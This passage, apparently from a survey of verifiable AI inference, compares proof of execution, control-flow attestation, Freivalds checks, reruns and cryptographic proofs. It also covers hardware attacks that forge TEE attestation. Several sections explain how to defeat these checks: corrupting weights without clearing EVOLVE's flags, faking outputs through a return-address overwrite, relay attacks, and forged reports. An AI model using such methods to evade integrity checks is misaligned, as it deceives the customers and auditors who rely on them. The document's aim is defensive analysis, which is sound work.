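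An inference with this protection took 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) longer than one without it. Those times exclude signing the output, which took another 230.38 milliseconds. Kiri and colleagues argue that a comparable system would have to sign its output anyway, but a device that currently signs nothing would take about 20% longer.

The counter makes each request valid for only one run, so a compromised device can't keep taking pictures until it gets the answer it wants and then report only that one. The user's software would have to authorize every attempt, and the verifier would see from the counter that there had been extra runs.

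The proof does not identify the picture. For privacy, the inference code reads the picture directly from the camera, and the signature does not cover it. The verifier learns that the approved code read the sensor and that the output came from this reading, but can't use the proof to check a later claim that a particular picture was the input. The inference code could make this check possible by including a hash of the picture in its signed output. Even then, the verifier couldn't rule out that someone had held a photograph in front of the camera.

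Kiri and colleagues acknowledge that the proof no longer guarantees a correct result if the inference code has a vulnerability. Suppose the code copies the request's settings into memory without checking their length. An attacker can then send settings that overwrite a return address, so that the program skips the network, stores "no obstacle" as its output and returns normally. Turning off interrupts does not prevent this, because the approved code itself produces the false output. The secure world remains safe, but it receives an output from a completed run and signs it.

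### Proof of execution on a server

Switching off everything else on a server during each request would be impractical. A confidential virtual machine may contain several models that share a library, and the hardware protects the machine as a whole without separating the models. Some processors can create compartments inside the virtual machine, but each manufacturer does this differently.

EVOLVE, the system that Chantasantitam and colleagues built on Intel TDX, uses software to separate the models. A modified compiler routes most of the application's memory writes, and all calls whose destination is determined at run time, through a monitor. The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware, so the launch measurement covers it. It tracks which addresses contain each model's code, the shared library, the input and the output.

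A request names one model. During that request, the monitor treats the shared library as part of that model's code, and it keeps four flags:

| Flag | Starts at | Changes when |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 | The monitor starts the requested model, which sets the flag to 1 |
| Finish | 0 | The model's code returns, which sets it to 1 |
| Memory writes | 1 | The application tries to write to the stored input, the monitor or the flags, or code outside the requested model writes to the output; either sets it to 0 |
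| Indirect calls | 1 | A call goes to another model's code, or into the protected firmware anywhere but at an approved entry point; either sets it to 0 |

The hardware-signed report contains the input, the output, the flags and the verifier's challenge. The verifier accepts the output only if all four flags are 1. If a faulty router lets the small model write the answer to a request for the large one, the memory flag is 0 and the user can reject the answer.

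Chantasantitam and colleagues used F*, a programming language designed for mathematical proofs, to prove that the monitor's basic checks are correct. For example, they proved that the address check returns "inside" exactly when the address lies in one of the listed ranges. The proofs do not cover the rest of the monitor or the compiler changes.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on decision trees and small neural networks. Including the time to produce the report, requests took 2.13 times as long on average for the neural networks and 1.07 times as long for the trees, which write to memory less often. Without the report, running a neural network took between 1.19 and 6.95 times as long. The researchers describe the total overhead as negligible, but that total includes about two and a half seconds for starting the virtual machine, which a working service does only occasionally.

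The absolute delays were short, the longest being 1.864 milliseconds on a network with about 1,240 units. Each monitored write takes roughly half a microsecond, so that delay corresponds to about 3,700 writes, or three per unit. If the same ratio held for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, monitoring would add about 6 milliseconds. Morbitzer and colleagues' recorder logs every pass through the inner loop, so at the speed of its queue it would add more than a second for the same layer.

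This estimate is for simple code on a CPU. EVOLVE covers only CPU inference, because its monitor can't detect writes that a GPU makes. EVOLVE also requires an application that runs without an operating-system kernel, and NVIDIA's drivers need one.

### Would a corrupted weight set a flag?

All the neural networks in these tests use the same library. It receives the layer sizes, weights and biases as data, and each model's own code does little more than call it. For the smallest pair of networks, the library takes up 3.6 kilobytes and each model's own code takes up 0.4 kilobytes. The compiled application includes the models, so the launch measurement should cover the weights as they were at start-up. This leaves open what happens if an attacker changes the weights later.

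Chantasantitam and colleagues mention corrupted weights as one reason launch attestation is not enough. Yet their list of violations that clear a flag does not include writing to the weights, and under their protocol all events not on the list proceed. In EVOLVE, the write from the earlier weight-swap example would go to the monitor, which would let it through because the address is not in the input, the output, the flags or the monitor's own memory. The library would then compute −1 instead of 3 for the requested model and write it to the output, with all four flags at 1.

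The processor might still block the write if the application kept its weights in read-only memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume read-only memory for code but do not mention it for weights. Adding the weights to the monitor's list of protected addresses would be a simple fix and would probably add little overhead, because the monitor already looks up the destination of every write it receives.

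The compiler's exception for temporary variables may leave another gap. These variables are kept in a separate area of memory, the stack, and writes to them bypass the monitor. Chantasantitam and colleagues argue that such writes can't reach the protected data, which is true if the program stays within the bounds of its variables. But if it stores a number in a temporary list at a position chosen by the user, without checking that position, the write could land far outside the stack. The monitor might miss this write, depending on how the compiler treats such lists, which is unclear from the description.

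### What control-flow evidence adds

EVOLVE's monitor does not check ordinary branches, so it can't detect a loop that stops too soon. If an attacker halves the stored length of a dot product, the write clears no flag, the library returns normally, and the report attests to a sum of only half the products. A check of the execution path would reject this run.

The same applies to VECODI if a laser pulse ends a loop early, as in the experiments by Gaine and colleagues. Kiri and colleagues exclude such physical attacks, and their proof would still be valid after one because the code returns. A record of the loop count would reveal the fault if the attack did not affect the recorder. It would also expose the attacker who skipped the network by overwriting a return address. But a recorder that entered the secure world at every jump would add far more than 0.83 milliseconds, so counting only passes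 through the main loops might be a better compromise.

Control-flow evidence also works when the verifier doesn't know the inputs. Alice can use a graph check to look for forbidden jumps in the execution of Bob's request without seeing his prompt, whereas EXIA requires knowledge of what he was supposed to send. The trace can still reveal something about the prompt if the code has data-dependent branches.

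Signed hashes make a path check easier because they identify the model file the verifier uses to work out the loop counts.

A model hash, an input hash and a path check together do not detect changes to numbers in memory during the run. The monitor in EVOLVE could detect changes made by the application's own code, if its list included the weights, but not a bit flipped by a hardware fault. Detecting that requires checking the arithmetic, by repeating it or with a cryptographic proof.

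The table below shows which claims each kind of evidence supports, assuming the recorder or monitor works as designed. "Indirectly" means the claim follows if the expected inputs trigger no bug and the hardware makes no errors.

| Claim | Laminator | EXIA | VECODI | EVOLVE | Path check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program loaded this model | Yes | Yes, if the verifier knows the model or its hash | Yes | Yes, through the launch measurement | Architecture only |
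| The program received this input | Yes | Yes | No, the picture stays private | Yes | No |
| No unexpected data entered the program | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The requested operation started and finished | No | Indirectly | Yes, unless an attacker exploits a bug in it | Yes | Yes |
| No other code wrote the output | No | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, apart from the possible gap for temporary lists | No |
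| Every loop made the right number of passes | No | Indirectly | No | No | Yes |
| The weights did not change after loading | No | Indirectly | Only against other software | No | Only if the change alters a branch or loop count |
| The model reached a stated accuracy on a named test set | Yes, with a separate attestation | No | No | No | No |
| This particular answer is right | No | No | No | No | No |

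## Can an output be checked without trusting the run that produced it?

If a weight changes in memory during an inference, every signed hash and flag can stay intact even though the output no longer follows from the model and the input. A verifier can detect this by checking the arithmetic, regardless of which path the program took or whether an attacker controlled the machine during the run.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

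Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, but checking a claimed product takes far fewer. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses this to let an SGX enclave hand work to an untrusted GPU. The GPU multiplies the matrices, and the enclave checks the results and computes the other steps, such as ReLU. In the image classifier VGG16, those steps make up about 1.5% of the computation.

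The check is an algorithm that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the GPU returns C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The enclave picks a random vector s and compares Cs with A(Bs). This takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² scalar multiplications. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion to recompute AB by the standard method.

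Here is a small case, with each inner bracket holding one row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]], claimed C = [[4, 4], [10, 8]], s = (1, 2)

Bs = (2, 5), so A(Bs) = (2 + 10, 6 + 20) = (12, 26)

Cs = (4 + 8, 10 + 16) = (12, 26)

The two sides agree, and C is the right product. If the GPU had returned 9 instead of 8, Cs would be (12, 28) and the enclave would reject the result.

A wrong product can still pass by chance. The claim [[4, 4], [12, 7]] has two wrong entries, but its second row gives 12 + 14 = 26, so it passes with this vector. Anyone who controlled the GPU and knew s in advance could always construct such a claim, so the enclave has to keep s secret.

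Suppose the enclave draws each entry of s independently and uniformly from a set S of numbers. If C is wrong, the error C − AB has a row d that is not all zeros, and C passes only if Σⱼ dⱼsⱼ = 0. Once every entry of s is fixed except one where d is not zero, at most one value of the remaining entry makes the sum zero. A wrong product passes with probability at most 1/|S|, and k independent repetitions reduce this to 1/|S|ᵏ. Slalom draws from about a million numbers and runs the test twice, so for a network with 50 layers, the chance that any wrong result passes is at most about 1 in 22 billion.

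The test requires exact equality, so it does not work directly on the floating-point numbers that networks normally use. Even a GPU that computes correctly rounds its results, so the two sides of the comparison would differ slightly. Accepting small differences would let an attacker make small changes, and the probability bound would no longer hold. Tramèr and Boneh therefore multiply every weight and input by 2⁸ and round to a whole number, so 0.3 becomes 77. They check the results modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, which is larger than any value in the networks they used, so no value wraps around. The conversion reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

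For a layer y = Wx, the enclave can save more work by computing sW once in advance. It then checks that s·y = (sW)·x, which takes 8,192 multiplications for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, instead of 16.8 million. The check should also expose a Rowhammer flip in the GPU's copy of the weights, since sW comes from the original weights and stays in the enclave. A swapped model or a hijacked GPU kernel would also fail the check if it changed a product.

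Compared with running everything in the enclave, the test increased throughput by up to 20.3 times for VGG16. For MobileNet, which does little arithmetic per layer, the gain was 3.6 to 6.4 times. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so inference with the test is still substantially slower than on an unprotected GPU. The basic version also exposes the user's data to the GPU. Hiding the data with random masks reduced the gains to between 4 and 11 times.

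The enclave's own code is the remaining weak point. An attacker who hijacked it could skip the test and accept any result.

### Running the inference again

A verifier without an enclave beside the GPU can repeat the inference later and compare the answers. If it uses its own inference software, it can also find bugs in the provider's software, which a path check misses. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

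But honest reruns often differ, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In the 16-bit format with ten fraction bits, the numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 does the same. If the two 1s are added together first, the total is 2,050.

The order depends on the type of GPU, the kernels and how many requests the GPU processes together. A tiny difference can change which token the model outputs, and every later token depends on that one. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that ran a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times on the same input, always taking the most likely token. The runs produced 80 different texts.

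One solution is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever other requests are running. The popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted them, according to *LLM-42* (2026). The verifier can then demand an exact match, but only if it uses the same software and type of GPU as the provider. *LLM-42* instead generates tokens in the ordinary way, verifies them in a separate step and goes back if it finds a mismatch. An operator can reserve this for requests that need reproducible answers, such as those in an audit.

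The alternative is to allow for rounding. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a method called Token-DiFR, which uses the way many services sample tokens. For each possible token i, the service adds random noise gᵢ to the model's score ℓᵢ and picks the token with the largest

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where the temperature T controls how random the choice is. The noise comes from a seed. A verifier that knows the seed can calculate the same noise, so only rounding should make its choices differ from an honest provider's.

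The verifier runs the model once over the prompt and the provider's whole answer. For each token, it subtracts the score of the provider's choice from the highest score at that position. If the top scores are 7.31 for "red" and 7.29 for "scarlet", and the provider chose "scarlet", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. A gap of 3 would be suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those of known honest runs. Because the verifier already has the answer, it can process the tokens in parallel, often three to five times as fast as generating them.

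In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. Token-DiFR distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the 16-bit original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when the attention layers' intermediate results were stored in 8 bits.

Mixed hardware made detection harder. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, differences between A100 and H200 GPUs masked a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When the hardware and software matched, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

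A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed fingerprints of the network's intermediate values. It detected 4-bit weights within two tokens, but the provider has to save the fingerprints. They also do not show that the model generated the text, because a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and send valid fingerprints.

These results are strong evidence that a verifier can catch a provider that routinely runs a cheaper model. They are weaker evidence that it can catch a single altered answer, because one changed word hardly affects an average over thousands of tokens. The verifier could also look for unusually large gaps, but it might not rerun that answer. If 1% of answers are wrong, rerunning 300 random ones has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If only one answer is wrong and the verifier reruns a random 1% of all answers, it has a 1%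 chance of rerunning the wrong one.

The verifier also needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model never has them. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer instead reruns selected blocks of the computation inside a TEE and checks whether the results agree within a tolerance. The weights can then stay hidden from the customer, but the customer has to trust the TEE's hardware again.

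### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check an answer without the weights and without trusting the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without listing them. With each answer y, it then proves that

y = F(W, x, r),

where W is the committed weights, x is the prompt and r is a random seed that the provider did not choose. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of this statement.

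In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the prover commits to the intermediate numbers of the inference and shows that they satisfy a huge set of equations, such as those for each matrix product. Checking random combinations of the equations exposes errors, much as a random vector does in Freivalds' test. The prover has no enclave to keep the random numbers secret, so it calculates them by hashing its commitments. Changing an intermediate number to suit the random numbers would change the hash, and therefore the random numbers too.

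The equations hold only modulo a prime p, which in Sable is about 2.13 billion. Since 5 and p + 5 are equal modulo p, a dishonest prover might satisfy an equation with the wrong whole number. Solberg therefore adds limits that keep both sides of each equation below p.

The largest model in these results is Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the system that proves its inferences, FlashProve. Solberg compares it with Sable and with zkLLM, a system from 2024:

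| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | No |

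These times exclude the one-time commitment to the model, which took FlashProve 2,324 seconds. Verifying a Sable proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one CPU core, depending on the model and the number of tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 2.36 seconds for zkLLM on the smaller Llama-2-7B.

These proofs have improved quickly. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called them impractical, citing an estimate based on zkLLM that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, whereas one Sable proof covers the whole text. For Qwen2.5-32B, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference, and a 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents in rented GPU time. Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times the prompt-processing time of an ordinary eight-GPU server.

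FlashProve and Sable also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token after a 1,024-token text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply with a looser test, but it does not check random sampling and cannot detect that the provider cut a reply short. A Sable proof covers every generated token, how it was sampled, and where the reply ends.

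A 4,096-token Sable proof for Qwen2.5-32B takes up 134.8 megabytes, compared with about 18.8 for a FlashProve proof. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so the system currently suits open models.

Both systems' proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, so the provider has to serve that version for the proof to apply. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original model at 86.3% of positions. The difference was much smaller on exam-style questions, with the two Qwen3 models scoring within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

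Song avoids the conversion by checking a random sample of the original floating-point computation, with a tolerance for each operation. None of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic failed this test. But with the default settings, the test isn't guaranteed to catch a provider that skips just under half of the computation or replaces just under half of the tokens. Lowering that limit to a tenth increases the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work, and one changed word in a long answer could still go undetected.

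Sampling can make proofs very fast. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to the network's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along one path through its neurons. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. Like averaging over many tokens, this suits a customer who wants to know whether the provider generally runs the right model, but not one who depends on a single answer.

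### How these checks compare with control-flow attestation

| Method | What a pass establishes | Cost | Who needs the weights | Hardware the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test in Slalom | Every matrix product is almost certainly right | 3.6 to 20.3 times faster than running everything in the enclave | The enclave and the GPU | The enclave's processor |
| Exact recomputation | This model gives this answer | One more inference per checked answer | The verifier | Its own |
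| Token-DiFR | The provider probably ran the stated model and settings | One pass over each checked answer | The verifier | Its own |
| Sable | The whole answer follows from the committed weights and the prompt | 41 to 50 times the inference time for Qwen2.5-32B | Only the provider | None of the provider's |
| Control-flow attestation | The program made only permitted jumps, or took the expected path | 15.5 to 120 times the running time on a GPU, with every block recorded | The verifier, if the expected path depends on them | The processor that runs or protects the recorder |

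The overheads were measured on different models and machines, so the comparison is rough, but a full GPU trace seems to add about as much overhead as a proof of the whole inference, and it establishes much less about the answer. Recording the trace also slows the inference itself, whereas the provider can produce a proof after sending the answer. Proof of execution adds less overhead, about doubling the running time for the small networks of Chantasantitam and colleagues, but it does not check the arithmetic either.

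For a customer who only wants to know whether an answer came from the right model, checking the result is therefore usually better than recording the program's execution path. Small programs are an exception, because recording their path can add very little overhead. Slalom's enclave may be a suitable target, since it leaves the long matrix multiplications to the GPU, and a trace could show that the enclave's check of the GPU's results was not skipped.

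### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

A failed check shows that something is wrong but rarely why. Freivalds' test can identify the layer with the wrong product, but the cause could be a flipped bit, a swapped model file or an intruder.

In the earlier example of the weight changed on Monday, rerunning Tuesday's question would show that the answer was wrong. A full control-flow log from Monday could then help the operator find the attacker's request and perhaps the bug. Restoring the weight without fixing that bug would let the attacker return on Wednesday. If the log showed no forbidden jumps, faulty memory or a bad model file would be a more likely cause.

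The operator has to record the trace before anyone knows whether it will be needed. To avoid slowing the service, the operator could instead store the requests and replay them later on a separate machine with recording switched on. The replay might miss an attack that depended on the exact state of the server's memory. The operator would also have to keep customers' prompts, which many confidential services promise not to do.

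An intruder may hijack the inference server to copy prompts or weights without changing the results. Freivalds' test, recomputation and a cryptographic proof would all accept those results because they are correct. A graph check could still detect the jump that let the intruder in.

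## What has to be trusted for the evidence to count?

A graph check exposes an intruder who has hijacked a run only if the record of the jumps is genuine. That record passes through a processor, its firmware and a recorder before it reaches the verifier, who compares it with a graph that somebody else may have supplied. If any of these components is faulty or compromised, or the graph's supplier is mistaken or dishonest, a matching trace may come from a hijacked run or be fabricated.

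### Six assumptions behind a matching trace

Suppose Alice asks a chatbot a question, and her software receives signed evidence that the inference took the expected path. She has to assume the following:

- The processor isolates the enclave and keeps its signing keys secret. Anyone who obtains a key can sign any measurement and any trace without running the program.
- The firmware works correctly. It helps to set up the isolation and compute the measurement, so a flaw in it can let the host into a running enclave or make the hardware sign a false measurement.
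- The recorder notes every jump, and nobody can alter its notes. Otherwise an attacker can leave out the one jump that matters.
- The reference graph describes the right program and permits only the jumps its author intended. If it permits too many, the verifier will accept some attacks.
- The verifier applies the test honestly, and its answer reaches Alice unaltered. A dishonest verifier can approve anything.
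- The report is fresh and comes from the machine that handled her question. Otherwise the host can show her yesterday's clean run, or another server's.

A leaked signing key does the most damage, because an attacker who has it can forge evidence that passes every other check, including the one for Alice's fresh nonce. Forgery is especially easy when the code's control flow does not depend on data, because the attacker can calculate the single expected path once and attach it to any answer, even one from a much smaller model.

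Alice can't inspect the firmware herself. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the lowest layers are closed-source, so users have to trust the chip's manufacturer for them. The signed report does include their security versions, and a verifier can refuse old ones. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes comparing a platform's report with a signed reference after an update. But this protects only against known flaws, so a platform running the newest version can still be vulnerable. When Google reviewed version 1.5 of TDX, it found a vulnerability that let the host fully compromise a confidential virtual machine.

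It is also hard to be sure that a report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. A service normally ties its report to a connection by including an encryption key in the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes tests of attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol behind secure websites. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks, in which the client checks a legitimate server's report but encrypts its data to a malicious machine. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp was among the affected products. A signed trace sent over such a connection could be equally misleading, because it might describe a run on the legitimate server.

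### What each design trusts

The table compares the main designs by their trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a design's claims to hold. The last column lists what an attacker may control without invalidating the evidence, under each design's own assumptions.

| Design | Trusted hardware | Trusted software | What the attacker may control |
|---|---|---|---|
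| C-FLAT | Arm processor with TrustZone | Recorder in the secure world | The monitored program's data |
| GuaranTEE | Intel processor with SGX | Recorder in the program's enclave, verifier in another | The host and the program's data |
| HPCCFA | RISC-V processor and its counters | Keystone's security monitor, verifier's enclave | The host and the program's jumps |
| *WarpGuard* | CPU and GPU | Operating system, GPU driver, CUDA software, recorder, verifier | The application and its GPU kernels |
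| EXIA | AMD processor with SEV-SNP | Recorder at the highest privilege level | The host and the application |
| VECODI | Arm microcontroller with TrustZone | Program in the secure world, inference code | Other software on the device |
| EVOLVE | Intel processor with TDX | Monitor in the firmware, modified compiler | The host and other models' code |
| Sable | None of the provider's | The customer's checking program | The provider's whole machine |

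The first four designs record control flow, so they also need a correct reference graph or set of expected paths. *WarpGuard* requires trust in the most software, and also in the local channels that carry its traces. HPCCFA requires much less, but Pott and colleagues still assume that the TEE and the processor are free of bugs, and they exclude hardware attacks. Only Sable would be unaffected if the provider's processor failed to protect its secrets.

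### Forged reports

Researchers showed several times in 2025 and 2026 that processors can fail in this way. Three attacks in 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but on these servers the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them, and may be able to work out a secret from the pattern.

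Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers did not have this weakness. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel changed the encryption to increase the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A large language model needs far more than 512 megabytes, so the change that made room for such models in Intel's enclaves also weakened the encryption.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the WireTap attack to extract an SGX attestation key, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. An attacker with the key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code unprotected, the researchers explained in The Hacker News (2025). Another attack, Battering RAM, reached protected data by tampering with the signals between processor and memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers took part, says that the weakness lies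 in the hardware's architecture and that the attack leaves no trace.

TEE.fail extended this work to newer memory and to TDX. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine whose status was fully trusted and up to date, so a verifier that required the latest firmware would still have accepted the machine. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run GPU workloads without any TEE protection. One of the applications they attacked was a front end for a language model. On AMD hardware, they extracted signing keys from an encryption library inside a confidential virtual machine, which exposes the program's secrets but is not enough by itself to forge a report.

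| Attack | Platforms | Access needed | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on the same generation, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and a board costing under €50 | Both: out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, all with DDR5 memory | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Both: out of scope; AMD plans no fix |

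Intel and AMD say their threat models have always excluded physical attacks of this type (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025; AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025; AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards but worries about hackers or other tenants. Chuang and colleagues object that many services use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, who can open the server. Some of these services now check that the hardware is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors at known locations. These checks make the attacks harder, but users then have to trust whoever guards the building.

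*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can forge an attestation without the signing key. The attack uses an interposer board that costs about $159 in parts and drops some writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data. It affects TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5 memory. On TDX, the researchers replaced the launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a legitimate one, and the hardware produced a valid signature for the false measurement. Someone has to visit the server once to install the board, but the rest of the attack runs in software.

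Other forgeries need no physical access. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde faked attestation on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors by exploiting the network that connects the parts of the chip. They needed only control of the hypervisor, which SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the same network. AMD treated both as vulnerabilities, released firmware updates, and gave one of the *BREAKFAST* flaws a severity score of 8.5 out of 10 (AMD, 2026). But in September 2026, XCA's *Mior* presented another software-only attack through this network that can forge valid reports.

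Control-flow attestation can't detect any of these forgeries, because its evidence relies on the same hardware. If an attacker can make a processor attest to a program that isn't running, the attacker's program can also supply a perfect trace. GuaranTEE's separate verifier wouldn't help, since the attacker could impersonate both enclaves. Alice would need a check that doesn't rely on the provider's hardware, such as rerunning the model or verifying a cryptographic proof.

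### Disturbed execution under a genuine report

A trace may be more useful when the report is true but the host interferes with the program afterwards. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found that a malicious hypervisor can do this to confidential virtual machines on AMD processors by shifting the stack pointer, which tracks a program's position among its return addresses and temporary data. The program may then return to the wrong place or read the wrong value, though nobody has changed its code or read its memory.

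The attacker needs control of the hypervisor but no physical access. Simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share one core, must also be switched on. The launch measurement remains correct throughout the attack.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated four attacks. Their descriptions suggest what a control-flow trace would show in each case, provided the recorder kept working:

| Result of the attack | What happened inside the virtual machine | Would control-flow attestation detect it? |
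|---|---|---|
| Control of the operating-system kernel | The kernel ran a chain of gadgets | Yes, a graph check should find forbidden jumps |
| Remote login without the password | A function returned too far up a chain of calls | Yes, with a shadow stack |
| Administrator rights without the password | The program read the wrong user number | Only if the verifier knew which user had asked |
| Theft of a private encryption key | One half of a signature calculation went wrong | Probably not, as the jumps need not change |

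An inference engine could have similar faults. If a shifted pointer made the dot product read its length as 256 instead of 512, a path check would reject the run. But if the pointer made the engine read the wrong temporary value in a sum, the trace would probably still match the expected one.

A recorder inside the virtual machine might fail, though, because it has its own stack and the hypervisor can time the shift to a single instruction. The hypervisor could then make the recorder skip or misread an entry. HPCCFA's arrangement, in which trusted firmware measures from outside the virtual machine, would probably be safer.

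Zhang and colleagues write that the flaw fully breaks SEV-SNP's integrity protection, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates it 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on a newer one. These scores seem too low for an attack that can take over the kernel of a protected machine.

AMD lists its EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 server processors as affected. CISPA, the German research centre where the team works, gives a wider range, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The attack also worked on a chip from the 7002 series, which AMD lists as unaffected. The difference may arise because that series supports only versions of the protection older than SEV-SNP.

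AMD began releasing fixes at the end of June 2025, more than six months before the flaw became public. It also publishes the minimum microcode version a verifier should demand for most affected processors. On older microcode, switching off multithreading stops the attack, and the attestation report shows whether the virtual machine's policy allows multithreading. For this flaw, launch attestation with a strict version check therefore requires fewer resources and is more reliable than a trace. Runtime evidence would matter more for a similar flaw that nobody has reported yet.

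Some attacks only read data. *SKYFALL*, published in November 2026, describes one that lets privileged software recover data from confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The attack changes neither the measurement nor the program's path, so neither kind of attestation would show it. It could also expose whatever a recorder keeps in the virtual machine, including its keys.

### Who may read the trace

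A trace is itself sensitive, because side-channel researchers have recovered network architectures, and with some engines whole prompts, from less detailed records of an execution. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advises programmers to prevent such leaks by following its guidance on side channels. But an operator who sent a full log to an outside verifier would deliberately disclose much of the same information.

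Sending a hash instead of the log can still reveal the chosen token. In the simple sampling program, the number of loop passes identifies that token, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 entries and the rest of the path known, there are only 100,000 possible hashes. An ordinary computer can calculate all of them in about a second and find the one that matches. Mixing a secret random number into the hash would prevent this, but the verifier would then need the secret.

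It is safer to let a trusted program read the trace and pass on only the result. HPCCFA's verifier suits this because it runs in an enclave on the same machine. Pott and colleagues put it there mainly for speed, but this also means nobody outside has to see the counts. Alice would need only a signed "valid" or "invalid" and the identity of the verifier's code.

The timing of a verdict can leak a little information. If the verifier stores earlier results to save time, it returns a verdict sooner for a path it has already checked than for a new one, and the host can measure the difference. A fixed waiting time would hide this difference but slow down answers.

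A verdict without the log also does little to help the operator fix a failure, because it doesn't show which jump went wrong. The enclave could encrypt the log and release it only when a check fails, to someone the operator and the user have both agreed on. If the code's control flow depends only on public sizes, only the architecture still needs protection.

### When the owner is the one being checked

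In an audit of an AI model, the company that owns the model, and perhaps the machine it runs on, has an interest in the result. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the company can't train on them, and the company wants to keep the model's weights secret. Trask and colleagues, a team from Google, the software non-profit OpenMined and several evaluation bodies, put the questions and the weights into an enclave that neither side can look into.

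Each side checks the enclave's attestation report, then uploads its code and its secret data. A program runs only after both have approved it, so the company can't secretly repeat the test until it gets a good score. Either side may hide parts of its code, but the enclave then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as matrix operations that can't send data over the network. Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off but has no other privileges.

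The team used this design to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished safety questions from the AILuminate benchmark. The test ran on Google Cloud, using an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the questions and judged the answers.

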